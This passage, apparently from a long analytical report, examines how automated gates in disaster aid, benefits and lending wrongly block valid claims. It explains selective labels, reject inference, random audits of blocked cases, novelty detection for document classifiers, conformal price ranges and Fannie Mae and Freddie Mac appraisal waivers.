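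In 2021 FEMA began accepting more kinds of evidence of ownership nationwide, such as receipts for major repairs, and let some applicants certify their own ownership. When someone still could not prove ownership, FEMA would send an inspector instead of making the applicant appeal, according to Axios' *FEMA ends policy that denied disaster aid to thousands of Black families* (2021). By December 2022, FEMA (2022) reported, more than 100,000 additional owners and renters had received over $559 million because of the change. This is the closest thing to a measurement of what the old rule blocked, but it may include false claims because FEMA did not estimate how many of the newly approved claims were false.

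The problem has continued on a smaller scale. *Fractured and Forgotten* (Berko and Cohen, 2026) examines heirs' property, homes that relatives inherit together without formally recording the transfer. Across disasters between 2022 and 2025, the median rejection rate over proof of ownership was about 6.7%, and it reached 10.36% after Hurricane Francine in Louisiana. An heir who wants to certify ownership in a written statement must supply a death certificate for the relative who left the house, and the storm may have destroyed that certificate. As of August 2025, FEMA offered no template for the statement, so heirs or their lawyers had to draft it themselves.

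### Denials that auditors checked

Confirmed error rates for asset blocks are hard to find. Medicaid agencies may not deny an applicant solely on data from an asset verification system, and CBPP gives no count of wrongful denials that began with such data. Two American benefit programs measure wrongful denials, but they are only an analogy. Their decisions depend more on income, work history and procedure than on assets, and officials make many of them without an automated gate.

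Between 9% and 19% of unemployment insurance denials over a ten-year period were improper, according to *Workers Denied*, a National Employment Law Project brief based on federal audit data. The causes included misapplied law, incomplete employer reports and questions that confused applicants. In SNAP, the US food-aid program, 17% of decisions to deny, end or suspend benefits were inaccurate in fiscal 2023, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. A higher figure on that page, 44.5%, also counts correct decisions with a late notice or a procedural fault.

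These rates do not transfer to a lender's gate, but they show that large organizations can refuse many valid claims for years, and that the extent of the problem becomes clear when someone checks the refusals.

### Why the blocks stay unseen

Most gate owners learn about errors from what happens after an approval. If a lender approves a borrower whose savings don't exist, it eventually finds out. When the gate blocks a submission, the case ends, so the owner doesn't learn whether the submission was valid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the gate's decisions determine which submissions are ever found to be valid or invalid.

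Suppose a gate receives 10,000 submissions, approves 8,000 and blocks 2,000. Later events expose 80 of the approvals as false, so selective risk is 1%. It would be 1% whether none of the blocked submissions were valid or all 2,000 were. More data on approvals would not show how many were valid. An owner who watches only selective risk may even see it fall as the gate starts to block whole categories of valid submissions.

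Applicants could supply the missing information by complaining, but few do. GAO found that about 153,000 people appealed FEMA decisions between 2016 and 2018, or 3.5% of those FEMA had referred to the aid program. At most 9% of the 1.7 million people FEMA declared ineligible appealed. According to García, lawyers who help applicants for free told reporters that people give up because the guidelines are confusing and appeals take too much time. Applicants with incomes below $10,000 appealed more than twice as often as those with incomes of $50,000 or more, so poverty alone does not explain the low rate. Delay may also matter, since a family with a hole in its roof may borrow money to repair it while waiting. FEMA took an average of 100 days to reach a final decision in Puerto Rico, compared with 35 in the states.

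Sometimes outsiders cannot count the refusals. When the American Bar Association's *The Lack of Proof of Ownership in Puerto Rico* appeared, FEMA had not published how many people it had turned down over ownership. A legal aid group had its own record of 48,000 families.

The operator could investigate but often has little reason to, because false approvals cost it money while false blocks mostly cost the applicant. The cost rule has the same imbalance if an owner enters only its own losses. In the earlier example, a false block costs $400 and a review costs $20, so blocking is cheaper than review only if the probability that the submission is valid is below 0.05. If the owner bears only $25 of the $400 and counts only that, the threshold rises to 0.8.

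Public audits can have the same bias. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays cash benefits to older and disabled people with few assets, and the Social Security Administration checks their accounts by querying banks. SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration Makes Progress on Improper Payments* (2025) estimates that more frequent checks could have prevented about $2 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2023. An earlier audit, SSA OIG's *Supplemental Security Income Recipients Who Underreport Financial Account Balances* (2024), looked at people who said they had less than $400 in the bank. It estimated that 198,960 recipients had received $718 million in improper payments, according to a statement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office on Capitol Releases. Changes after the agency's last check caused 89% of the overpayments from excess bank balances. But an estimate of overpayments cannot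 include anyone who lost benefits because a bank search returned a stranger's account.

States with a SNAP payment error rate above 6% will have to pay part of the program's costs, according to Grocery Dive. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%. The rate covers households that received benefits, including those that got too little, but not households that the state wrongly turned away. A state could therefore lower its rate by refusing doubtful cases.

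### How retraining makes it worse

An owner who retrains a gate on its past decisions can turn a temporary weakness into a permanent one. Suppose 200 applicants a year send passbooks and 180 of the passbooks are genuine. In the first year the gate approves 50 and blocks 150. The owner then labels approved submissions as true and blocked ones as false, and trains a new model. Only 25% of passbooks in these data are labeled true, although 90% are genuine. If the model can use little besides the document type, it will score passbooks near 0.25. With a threshold of 0.83, the gate now blocks all 200, so no passbook is labeled true in the following year's data.

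Ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake, because the owner would test each new model against labels from the same source. Each version would match those labels better than the last, and the owner would record this as a gain in accuracy.

Leaving the blocked cases out of the training data avoids false labels but gives later models few examples of them. The second model learns from 50 passbooks, and its successor may have none. Berko and Cohen describe how failed claims deepen distrust of officials in communities with informal ownership, and members of a savings cooperative who hear that the lender refuses passbooks may stop applying. Passbooks then become rare among new submissions too, which gives the gate's owner a plausible reason to think they do not matter.

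### Reject inference

Credit lenders have the same difficulty with loans, since they learn whether people repay only if they lend to them. The industry's correction is called reject inference, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have turned out and adding those estimates to the training data. It has several forms:

- In extrapolation, the lender fits a model to approved cases, uses it to predict the outcomes of rejected ones and then refits the model to both. This adds no information. With ordinary logistic regression, a lender that enters the predicted probabilities as outcomes gets back exactly the same coefficients, because every added case agrees perfectly with the model.
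- In reweighting, approved cases stand in for similar rejected ones. If the gate approved 20 of 100 submissions of some kind, each of the 20 counts five times. This works if the 20 resemble the other 80 in everything that matters. If the gate approved none, there is nothing to weight.
- In parcelling, the lender assumes that rejected cases are worse than approved ones with the same score, perhaps by a factor of two. If 5% of the approved claims in a score band were false, the lender assumes 10% for the rejected ones. The factor is a guess, and data on approvals cannot test it.
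- Some lenders obtain outside evidence, such as credit records that show whether a rejected applicant repaid a loan from someone else. This is real information, but it exists only for people who found another lender.

Reweighting can help near a threshold, where the gate has approved some submissions of each kind and the owner knows what influenced the decisions. Silent blocks tend to occur where the gate has approved almost nothing. In those cases, the first three methods replace missing answers with assumptions.

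The owner of an asset verification gate can find out whether a doubtful claim was true without approving it. If an applicant claimed to have $60,000 in the bank on the day she applied, her bank can still confirm whether she did after the gate has blocked her. Credit scoring lacks this check because nobody can observe whether a person would have repaid a loan she never received.

### Checking blocks at random

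To find valid submissions that were blocked, the gate's owner should take a random sample of blocked submissions and check each one independently, for example by contacting the bank or the donor of a gift, or by visiting the house. The list being sampled should include timeouts, abandoned applications and people who never received a score. Complaints and appeals are no substitute, because the people who appeal may not be representative. About 30% of the people who appealed to FEMA won, but applying that rate to all 1.7 million applicants ruled ineligible would give an unsupported estimate of 510,000 wrongful refusals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, or people with valid claims but poor paperwork may be the first to give up.

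Suppose the owner of the gate with 2,000 blocks samples 100 of them and finds that 30 were valid. The best estimate is that 30% of all the blocks, or 600, stopped a valid submission. The margin of error follows from the sample size:

- standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) = 0.046
- 95% margin = 1.96 × 0.046 = 0.09
- in submissions, 0.09 × 2,000 = 180

The owner can therefore estimate that the gate blocked about 600 valid submissions, give or take 180. That is precise enough to act on. If each false block costs $400, the average block costs $120, or $84 if only 21% of the blocked submissions were valid, the low end of the range. A review costs $20, so the owner should refer these submissions for review instead of blocking them. At the same price per case, the audit would cost $2,000, though a proper investigation may cost more than a routine review.

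Some cases can't be resolved because the applicant has moved or no longer answers the phone. If 30 claims prove valid, 50 prove false and 20 remain unresolved, between 30% and 50% of the sample is valid, or between 600 and 1,000 submissions before accounting for sampling error. Dropping the 20 would mean assuming that applicants who gave up had valid claims as often as those who stayed in touch.

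A sample of 100 may also include too few of a rare kind of submission to be informative. If 40 of the 2,000 blocks were passbooks, the sample would contain two on average and would have a 13% chance of containing none. The owner should sort the blocks by document type, issuer and recorded reason, then sample each group separately. It might as well check all 40 passbooks. These checks give the rate of false blocks, and the resubmission test for silent blocks can then show which false blocks unfamiliarity caused.

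Such audits are routine in unemployment insurance. The U.S. Department of Labor has states draw random samples of both paid and denied claims every week for investigation. A department template for the results gives separate rates of improper denial for three types of decision, each with a 95% interval. The rates in NELP's brief come from this program.

An owner should sample approvals in the same way, but a small sample with no errors can still miss a high error rate. Suppose an auditor checks 30 of the 8,000 approvals and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 30 correct approvals in a row is (1 − p)^30. That chance falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the owner cannot rule out an error rate of about 9.5%, or 760 false approvals. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks. To bring it down to 1%, the owner needs 299 checks without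 an error. By the same arithmetic, if the auditor checks 30 of the 2,000 blocked submissions and finds none valid, the gate may still have blocked as many as 190 valid ones.

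## Can a gate detect that a submission is unfamiliar?

To refer submissions it has no basis to judge, a gate must first recognize them. An owner can add a novelty check (out-of-distribution detection), which separately tests whether a submission resembles the training data. Such checks find some unfamiliar documents but miss many. In a 2026 audit of document classifiers, the best conventional check flagged one in twenty documents of known types as unfamiliar and still accepted more than half of the documents of unknown types.

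### Four ways to score familiarity

A novelty check scores each submission and refers it if the score is below a threshold. In the versions below, a higher score means more familiar. The owner can set the threshold using only familiar documents, for instance at the value that 95% of them exceed. But the owner can't tell from those documents how many unfamiliar ones will also exceed it.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. This is the largest of the probabilities that a document classifier computes from its logits, z₁ to z_K, one for each document type:

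maximum softmax probability = largest e^zᵢ ÷ (e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

The classifier already calculates a confidence score, so checking it takes little extra computation. However, the score can approach 1 on inputs far from the training data, so a high score doesn't show that a submission is familiar.

The energy score starts from the same logits but does not divide away their size:

energy = T × log(e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

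The energy score is T × log(sum of exp(logit/T)), where T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. Suppose one page has logits of 2, 1 and 0, and another has 10, 9 and 8. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so both pages get a maximum probability of 0.67, but their energy scores are 2.4 and 10.4. If familiar pages usually score about 10, the first page's low score marks it as unusual. This method fails when an unfamiliar page happens to produce a large logit.

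A third kind of check measures the distance to known examples. Before a network computes its logits, it turns the page into a list of numbers, called features. The owner calculates the average features μ for each document type, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features normally vary and which of them vary together. For a new page with features z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a type is

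d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The check measures a page's distance to the nearest document type, and a large distance means the page is unfamiliar. It divides the difference on each feature by that feature's normal variation, so the same difference adds more to the distance when the feature usually varies little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5 among bank statements, and a page differs from the average statement by 4 on both. The squared distance, d², is then (4 ÷ 1)² + (4 ÷ 5)² = 16.6, nearly all of it from the first feature. A simpler version measures the distance to the closest few training pages. OCBC's gate does something similar when it counts earlier documents with a matching layout.

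The fourth method compares the page with text, using a model such as CLIP, which turns both into vectors. The owner lists descriptions of the known types and adds a second list for things the gate should not accept. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, use a multimodal language model to suggest the second list. They apply softmax to the similarities with both lists and compute

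score = largest probability of a known type − 0.25 × largest probability of an unknown type

As an example with invented similarities, suppose the known types are bank statements and pay stubs, and the unknown ones are trust deeds and menus. A page with a similarity of 0.31 to bank statements, 0.22 to pay stubs, 0.23 to trust deeds and 0.15 to menus scores 0.209. A deed with similarities of 0.24, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.15 to the same types scores 0.185. The scores are close, but a threshold of 0.20 would separate the two pages.

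### Documents from outside the benchmark

Most published accuracy figures for document classifiers come from RVL-CDIP, a collection of documents from tobacco litigation. Larson and Leach, who audited the dataset, found that 23 of the 34 papers they surveyed tested classification only on RVL-CDIP. Every page in it dates from 2006 or earlier, and almost all are scans of paper.

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) first tested classifiers on documents from outside the benchmark. They assembled two sets from the web and DocumentCloud, a public repository with many government and legal records. One has 1,002 documents of types the benchmark covers, such as letters, invoices and resumes, mostly created after 2006 and never printed. The other has documents of types it does not cover, including court filings, sheet music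 and schedules. They counted 3,415 of these in 2022, and the 2026 audit uses 2,915.

In 2022, six classifiers that scored 87% to 93% on the benchmark's own test pages scored only 56% to 79% on new documents of known types. To test whether the models depended on scanner noise, Larson and colleagues added artificial noise to the new pages. This made little difference for most models, and the best model's accuracy fell by eight points. The lack of scanner noise was therefore probably not the main reason for the lower scores.

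The audit repeated the comparison with 25 models, and the table gives the accuracy of some of them. The last column is for models that Larson and Leach retrained after correcting the benchmark's wrong labels.

| Model | What it reads | Benchmark test pages | New documents, known types | New documents, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Image | 89.3% | 61.4% | 73.1% |
| DiT | Image | 92.8% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
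| RoBERTa | Text | 92.5% | 88.8% | 92.5% |
| LayoutLM | Text and word positions | 93.4% | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, positions and image | 94.8% | 83.7% | 97.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | Image, no training on the benchmark | 54.0% | 93.1% | – |

The seven image models that Larson and Leach fine-tuned on the benchmark lost 21.6 to 27.9 points on the new documents. Models that read only text, or text and word positions, lost 2.4 to 5.7 points.

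SigLIP 2, a zero-shot model, chose among the category names without any training on the benchmark. It and three similar models were 36 to 41 points more accurate on the new documents than on the old ones. The new set was easier in one respect, because the collectors included only clear examples of each type. The benchmark also has conventions an outsider would not guess, such as filing checks and bank statements under "budget". When the researchers described these conventions to the language model Llama 4 Maverick, it made 19% fewer errors on the old documents but only 4% fewer on the new ones.

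### Why the test scores misled

A test should use pages the model has not seen. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages had a copy or near-copy among the training pages. Some pairs were two scans of the same page, and others were the same form filled in twice. The share was 82% for specification sheets. The true figures are probably higher, because the search missed about one pair in six when the researchers checked it by hand.

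The pages also contained an incidental clue to the document's type. During the litigation, the parties stamped identification codes on their documents, and 92% of the benchmark's pages have one. Documents with neighboring numbers tend to be of the same type, perhaps because they came from the same files. A classifier given only information about the codes, such as their position and digits, named the right type 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. When the researchers erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of Donut, a public model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

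These two faults explain only part of the drop on new documents. The trained models lost 1.8 to 4.2 points on test pages without a detected copy, and the image models lost 3.1 to 4.8 points without the codes. The wrong labels did more damage. Training on corrected labels improved the image models by 10.0 to 15.7 points on the new documents, but by no more than about four points on the test pages. LayoutLMv3's gain came almost entirely from handwriting. It recognized 16% to 31% of the new handwritten pages before the correction, depending on the training run, and 93% after it. This weakness was largely hidden on the test pages because many of their labels contained the same mistakes as the training labels.

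An owner's own test set can have the same faults. For example, it may contain January's statement from an account whose February statement is in the training data, and the two are near-copies. Such a test set can reasonably estimate accuracy on next month's statements from the same bank, but it doesn't test accuracy on a new bank's statements. The owner can test that by keeping all documents from some banks out of the training data. A stamp that only approved files receive is as dangerous as the litigation codes, and the owner should remove it before training.

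### Telling known types from unknown ones

Larson and Leach then tested whether the models' scores were lower for documents of unknown types. They used thirteen models trained on the original labels, and compared the unknown documents first with the old test pages and then with the new documents of known types. The second comparison is closer to real use, because a working gate receives new kinds of statement alongside documents that are not statements. The table gives AUROCs for the energy score, with documents of known types expected to score higher.

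| Model | What it reads | Old test pages vs. unknown types | New documents vs. unknown types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | Image | 0.845 | 0.594 |
| VGG-16 | Image | 0.930 | 0.668 |
| Donut | Image | 0.960 | 0.840 |
| RoBERTa | Text | 0.857 | 0.871 |
| LayoutLM | Text and word positions | 0.865 | 0.858 |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, positions and image | 0.907 | 0.838 |

VGG-16's apparent success at detecting unknown types came mostly from detecting pages that did not look like old scans. When the known types looked modern too, the five older image networks in the test had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.67, not far above chance, with either the energy score or the maximum softmax probability. Text models kept their performance because their input does not include the page's appearance. The codes on the old pages also helped the image models, since erasing them reduced the models' AUROC by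 0.02 to 0.08.

Training on corrected labels usually helped in the harder comparison, but it didn't make the models more cautious. LayoutLMv3's average confidence rose from 0.96 to 0.99 on new documents of known types, and from 0.83 to 0.88 on documents of unknown types. The gap between the two averages narrowed slightly, even though the model's AUROC for confidence rose from 0.83 to 0.88. An owner who retrained the model and kept the old threshold would probably accept more unknown documents than before, so the threshold has to be reset after every retraining.

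A good AUROC does not guarantee that a check performs well at the threshold the owner uses. With LayoutLM and the old test pages, the four scores the researchers tried had nearly identical AUROCs. But at the threshold that accepted 95% of known documents, the share of unknown documents accepted ranged from 58% to 83%, depending on the score.

### What a reviewer would receive

In the harder comparison, the best result among the thirteen models came from LayoutLM with the energy score. At the threshold that kept 95% of the new documents of known types, it still accepted 59.5% of the documents of unknown types. Suppose an owner installed this check on a gate that receives 10,000 submissions, 300 of them of unknown types:

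- known types flagged: 9,700 × 0.05 = 485
- unknown types accepted: 300 × 0.595 = about 179
- unknown types flagged: 300 − 179 = 121
- total flagged: 485 + 121 = 606

Reviewers would receive 606 submissions, four out of five of them ordinary types. The check would miss 179 of the 300 unfamiliar submissions, which would go on to the gate's other tests with nothing to mark them as unusual. With an image network such as ResNet-50, which accepted 93.6% of unknown documents, the check would find 19 of the 300, compared with 15 if 5% of submissions were flagged at random.

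The better check may still be worth its cost. At $20 per review, 606 reviews cost $12,120, or about $100 for each unknown document found. If a false approval costs $2,000, the check pays for itself when the gate would otherwise have wrongly approved more than 5% of those documents. An error rate that high is quite likely for a gate that searches a trust deed for a bank balance. The cost per document found depends heavily on how common unknown types are. If only 30 of the 10,000 submissions were of unknown types, rather than 300, reviewers would receive about 511 submissions, only 12 of them of unknown types, and each one found would cost about $850.

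These figures assume that the owner set the threshold using new documents of known types. An owner who had only old documents could flag far more or far less than 5% of new submissions.

The audit also counts it as a success when a new document of a known type passes. That is right for sorting documents by type, but a statement from a bank founded last year would also be of a known type. If the owner wants a person to review such statements, this kind of check is unsuitable, and a list of the banks in the calibration set would work better.

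### What known examples cannot teach

Better scores might narrow the gap, but what a check can learn from familiar documents alone has a mathematical limit. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that in several settings, no method trained only on known examples can be guaranteed to approach the best possible detector for every kind of unknown input, even as the examples accumulate.

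One obstacle is that unfamiliar submissions can look like familiar ones. Suppose the model cannot distinguish some brokerage summaries, a type the gate does not handle, from bank statements. The gate should usually accept pages that look like this if one in 100 is a summary, but refer them if 99 in 100 are. Because the training set contains only bank statements, it would be the same in both cases, and any given method would learn the same detector. That detector must be wrong in one of the cases, and adding more bank statements to the training set would not fix this.

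The impossibility results do not rule out every useful check. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, and argued that some assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. A lender may know, for example, that nearly all its odd uploads are tax returns, deeds or photographs of the wrong page. This knowledge narrows the problem a great deal, but the lender learned it from past uploads rather than from its collection of bank statements.

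### Do these checks measure novelty?

Li and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025, in the paper with the classifier that calls an airplane a cat. They argue that novelty checks built on a classifier measure something other than novelty. The maximum softmax probability measures how clearly an input belongs to one known class rather than another. A familiar page that is half form and half questionnaire can therefore get a low score, while a page of an unknown type can get a high one, as the airplane can.

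Distance in feature space has a similar problem. The network learned features that separate the known classes, so it may have discarded whatever would distinguish an unknown one. A deed can then appear close to the bank statements, and a rare but legitimate statement can appear far from all of them. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers do not remove this mismatch. They also argue that the alternative, a generative model that estimates how likely each input is, has its own limitations.

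The 2022 document study found the kind of errors this argument predicts. Most of its models assigned a relatively large share of the unknown documents to the advertisement, presentation, scientific publication and resume categories. Larson and colleagues suggest that documents in these categories may look similar to much of the unknown set.

LayoutLM's energy score doesn't measure novelty, but it can still be useful. In the example above, it finds 121 of 300 unknown documents, with drawbacks that many lenders would accept. That is a reason to use the check but not to rely on it, since the other 179 documents still get through.

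Another reply is that owners care more about errors than novelty. If a model reads a new bank's statement correctly, referring it wastes $20, so a score for how likely the model is to be wrong might be more useful than one for how new the page is. This only partly solves the problem for asset verification, because a model can correctly identify a page as a bank statement and read its balance correctly when the owner has no evidence about how often statements of that kind are genuine.

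The objection is also weaker for models whose features were not chosen to separate a few known classes. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images and captions covering a wide range of subjects, so they are more likely to have a feature that distinguishes a deed from a statement.

### Vision-language detectors

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, examined why comparing images with text works. Detectors that use only images are good at noticing an unusual appearance, but can miss an ordinary-looking image of something the model was never meant to handle. A vision-language model can catch such an image by matching it to a description of an out-of-scope subject, or even to a phrase as vague as "an unrelated object". In their tests, adding noise to the images changed detection little, but rewording the descriptions changed it considerably. An owner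 who edits a description should therefore retest the gate, as after any other change to the model.

Unfamiliar photographs appear to be easy to detect. Xu and colleagues treated birds, cars, food and pets as known subjects, and scenes, textures and wildlife as unknown. At the threshold that kept 95% of known images, their best version accepted an average of 1.4% of unknown images. A method that used only the known descriptions accepted 5.8%, but simply taking the largest unscaled similarity to a known description accepted 1.6%, so the elaborate procedure for inventing unknown labels added little. It is also much easier to tell a car from a landscape than a court filing from a letter.

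The audit's results for SigLIP 2 on documents depended on which score the researchers computed from its similarities. The table shows the share of unknown documents accepted at the threshold that kept 95% of the known ones. Generalized entropy is a score that gives extra weight to the smaller probabilities.

| Score | Known documents: old test pages | Known documents: new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 92.9% | 37.0% |
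| Energy | 63.5% | 80.2% |
| Generalized entropy | 98.4% | 24.5% |

The 24.5% is far better than any of the thirteen trained models achieved. In the earlier example, the gate would flag 711 submissions, including 226 of the 300 unknown ones, and the other 74 unknown ones would pass. But an owner who compared the three scores on the old test pages would have chosen energy, which did worst on new documents, and 241 unknown submissions would have passed.

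Language models can also simply be given a "none of the above" option. Larson and Leach offered it to four open models that read the text of the unknown documents. The share that each model rejected depended on how the prompt described the categories:

- Llama 4 Maverick: 3% to 8%
- Mistral 7B: 8% to 20%
- gpt-oss-20b: 37% to 59%
- Qwen 3 32B: 51% to 64%

The models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers did not measure how often the models rejected documents of known types under the same prompts, and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. These figures are therefore not comparable with the 95% thresholds above.

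Fine-tuning a vision-language model on an owner's documents risks losing the broad knowledge that made the model useful for novelty checks. Tamang and colleagues propose keeping both the original and the fine-tuned model. Their method takes an image vector and a text vector from each model and adds up the similarities of all four image-text pairings. The maximum total is 4. If fine-tuning has rotated a page's image vector by an angle δ, the total cannot exceed 4 × cos(δ/2), so a rotation of 60 degrees limits it to 3.46. An unfamiliar page that the fine-tuned model wrongly matches must also match in the original model to score near 4. Tamang and colleagues report that this method beat strong CLIP-based methods on standard image benchmarks. The method offers no protection when both models make the same mistake, because fine-tuning may then have barely rotated the vector.

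The ranking of these checks can reverse from one set of documents to another, so an owner has to compare them on its own documents. The test needs recent documents of known types from sources outside the training data. It also needs documents of types the gate does not handle, which reviewers can set aside when they find them. With 300 documents of unknown types, a measured acceptance rate of 59.5% has a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish LayoutLM's result from SigLIP 2's best result, but not to detect small improvements on either.

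## Average error guarantees and unusual properties

Because novelty checks miss many unfamiliar submissions, an owner may rely on a cap on the gate's overall error rate, like the one on OCBC's gate. Such a cap applies to all approvals together, so it permits a very high error rate on one kind of submission as long as the overall rate stays under the cap. Property valuation is a good case for studying this because homes vary so much and a model's estimate can determine whether anyone visits the house.

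### A price range from past errors

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use a model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. The simplest version works with any model. As Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe it in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, the steps for a 90% range are:

1. Split past sales into two parts, and train the valuation model on the first.
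2. For each of the n sales in the second part, the calibration set, compute the difference between the model's estimate and the actual price, ignoring the sign.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this error to the estimate for a new home, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the range.

With 999 calibration sales, the position is 900. If the 900th smallest error is $60,000 and the model values a new home at $400,000, the range is $340,000 to $460,000. (The dollar amounts here and in later versions of this example are invented.) Adding the new home's error to the list makes 1,000 errors. If the home comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th. Interval coverage, the share of true prices that fall inside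 such ranges, is therefore at least 90% on average, even for a poor model, though its ranges will be wide.

This assumes exchangeability, which means that the probability of the data does not depend on their order. If someone shuffled the new sale in with the calibration sales, each sale would be equally likely to be the new one. An odd house does not break the assumption, provided that odd houses turn up as often as they did before. The assumption fails for a lender that expands into a new region, and it fails for every lender when prices fall.

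A lender can use such a range to decide which loans need an appraisal. Suppose an owner wants to borrow $320,000 against a house she says is worth $400,000. The lender skips the appraisal if the loan is at most 95% of the low end of the range. With a low end of $340,000, the limit is $323,000, and she needs no appraisal. If the range were $150,000 either way, the low end would be $250,000 and the limit $237,500, so the lender would send an appraiser.

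### What the average leaves out

Suppose this gate approves 10,000 valuations, 95% of them for suburban homes and 5% for remote ones. Among the suburban approvals 4% are wrong, and among the remote ones 60%:

- suburban: 9,500 × 0.04 = 380 errors
- remote: 500 × 0.60 = 300 errors
- total: 680 errors in 10,000 approvals, or 6.8%

An owner with a 10% error budget would be satisfied. Even if all 500 remote approvals were wrong, the total error rate would be 8.8%. A bigger calibration set would not help, because it would only make the 6.8% estimate more precise. The remote share of approvals would have to more than double, to about 10.7%, before the total error rate went over 10%.

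Price ranges have the same problem. If the 90th percentile of errors is $50,000 for suburban homes and $150,000 for remote ones, a pooled range of about $60,000 is slightly too wide for the first group and far too narrow for the second. In the lender's gate above, the remote owner would skip an appraisal she should have had.

### What no method can promise

Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with proving that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% interval coverage in any useful sense for each individual home, given everything the model knows about it. When features such as location vary continuously, a method that gave this guarantee for every possible distribution would need intervals of infinite average length for almost every home. Since no two homes share exactly the same features, the calibration set can't rule out that prices behave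 differently for homes with the new home's exact features.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee: 90% interval coverage in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of homes, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall target to 99.5%. The intervals would then miss 0.5% of all homes, and even if those homes all fell in one group that makes up 5% of the total, that group would still have 90% coverage. They proved that no method can do substantially better. If errors followed a bell curve, the 99.5% range would be 1.7 times as wide as the 90% range, so a $60,000 range would become about $102,000, even for the suburban homes that the model values well.

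These proofs are about guarantees that hold for any data, but house prices have some regularity, since two similar houses on one street usually sell for similar amounts. If a lender assumes that prices change smoothly with a home's features, it can get close to individual guarantees as its data grow. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists other compromises, including one that assumes the errors come from a mixture of distributions. I expect such assumptions to be least reliable for remote homes, where there are few sales to check them against.

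### Calibrating by group

A guarantee for particular groups is possible if the owner names the groups in advance and has enough data for that number of groups. The owner runs the procedure separately within each group, so remote homes get a range based on errors for remote homes. Where groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a range for every group a home belongs to and use the widest, so a remote home on leased land would get the wider of its two ranges.

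A group needs at least nine calibration sales to get a finite 90% range. With eight, the formula requires the ninth smallest of eight errors, so the range is infinite. This result is sensible because a gate can treat an infinite range as a reason to refer. Nine sales still do not justify much confidence, because the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have drawn. With nine sales, one set in 20 gives interval coverage below about 72%. With 999 sales, the corresponding figure is 88%.

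Reweighting instead corrects for a change in the mix of homes. Suppose remote homes go from 5% of approvals to 20%, while the error rates stay at 4% for suburban homes and 60% for remote ones. The overall error rate rises from 6.8% to 15.2%. If the owner knows both mixes, it can count each remote home in the calibration set four times (20 ÷ 5) and each suburban home 0.84 times (80 ÷ 95), then recalibrate. This restores the average error guarantee for the new mix, but remote homes can still have a much higher error rate than suburban ones. Reweighting also works only if the calibration set includes some remote homes and the relationship between a home's features and its price hasn't changed.

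### Which homes skip the appraisal

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both let lenders skip the appraisal on some loans. Fannie Mae calls this value acceptance, and Freddie Mac calls it automated collateral evaluation, or ACE. Each company's underwriting software offers the waiver, and the company then accepts the purchase price, or the lender's estimate for a refinance, as the home's value.

According to Fannie Mae's *B4-1.4-10, Value Acceptance* (2026), DU generally has to find an earlier appraisal of the same home in the company's database to make an offer. It does not use an appraisal that Collateral Underwriter flagged as an overvaluation or could not score. Freddie Mac's *Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE)* describes a mix of proprietary models, historical data and public records. Neither company gives the formula that turns these inputs into an offer. Homebuyer.com's *Freddie Mac Guidelines*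 reproduces the section of Freddie Mac's guide that lists the conditions. Freddie Mac's *Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE)* (2024), a summary for lenders, adds that manufactured homes are ineligible.

| | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible homes | One-unit main and second homes; investment properties only for a refinance | One-unit main and second homes |
| Value | Below $1,000,000 | Up to $1,000,000 |
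| Not eligible | Manufactured homes, leaseholds, renovation loans, homes with resale restrictions | Manufactured homes, leaseholds, renovation loans, most homes with resale restrictions |
| Lender must decline the offer | If it believes that what it knows about the home warrants an appraisal | If it knows of a serious defect, such as a leaking roof or failing foundation |
| Offer lasts | Four months | 120 days |

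Freddie Mac also limits the size of the loan. In March 2025, it raised the maximum for purchases from 80% to 90% of the home's value, according to Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor® (LPA) Feedback Message Updates* (2024).

The rules treat different kinds of unusual homes differently. An owner of a manufactured home always needs an appraisal, for a publicly available reason. This puts her at a disadvantage, since Freddie Mac says that a waiver saves $600 on average and that purchases with one close 14 days sooner. But her case is properly referred for appraisal, and she can still get the loan.

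Neither list of exclusions mentions rural homes or homes with few comparable sales, so their treatment depends on the software. Class Valuation's *What Lenders Need to Know About Freddie Mac's ACE Program* says that Freddie Mac's system takes into account how much comparable sales data is available, and that homes with strong data histories get most of the offers. This account comes from an appraisal company rather than Freddie Mac, and it includes no figures. If it is right, the software sends many remote homes to an appraiser even though no rule requires it.

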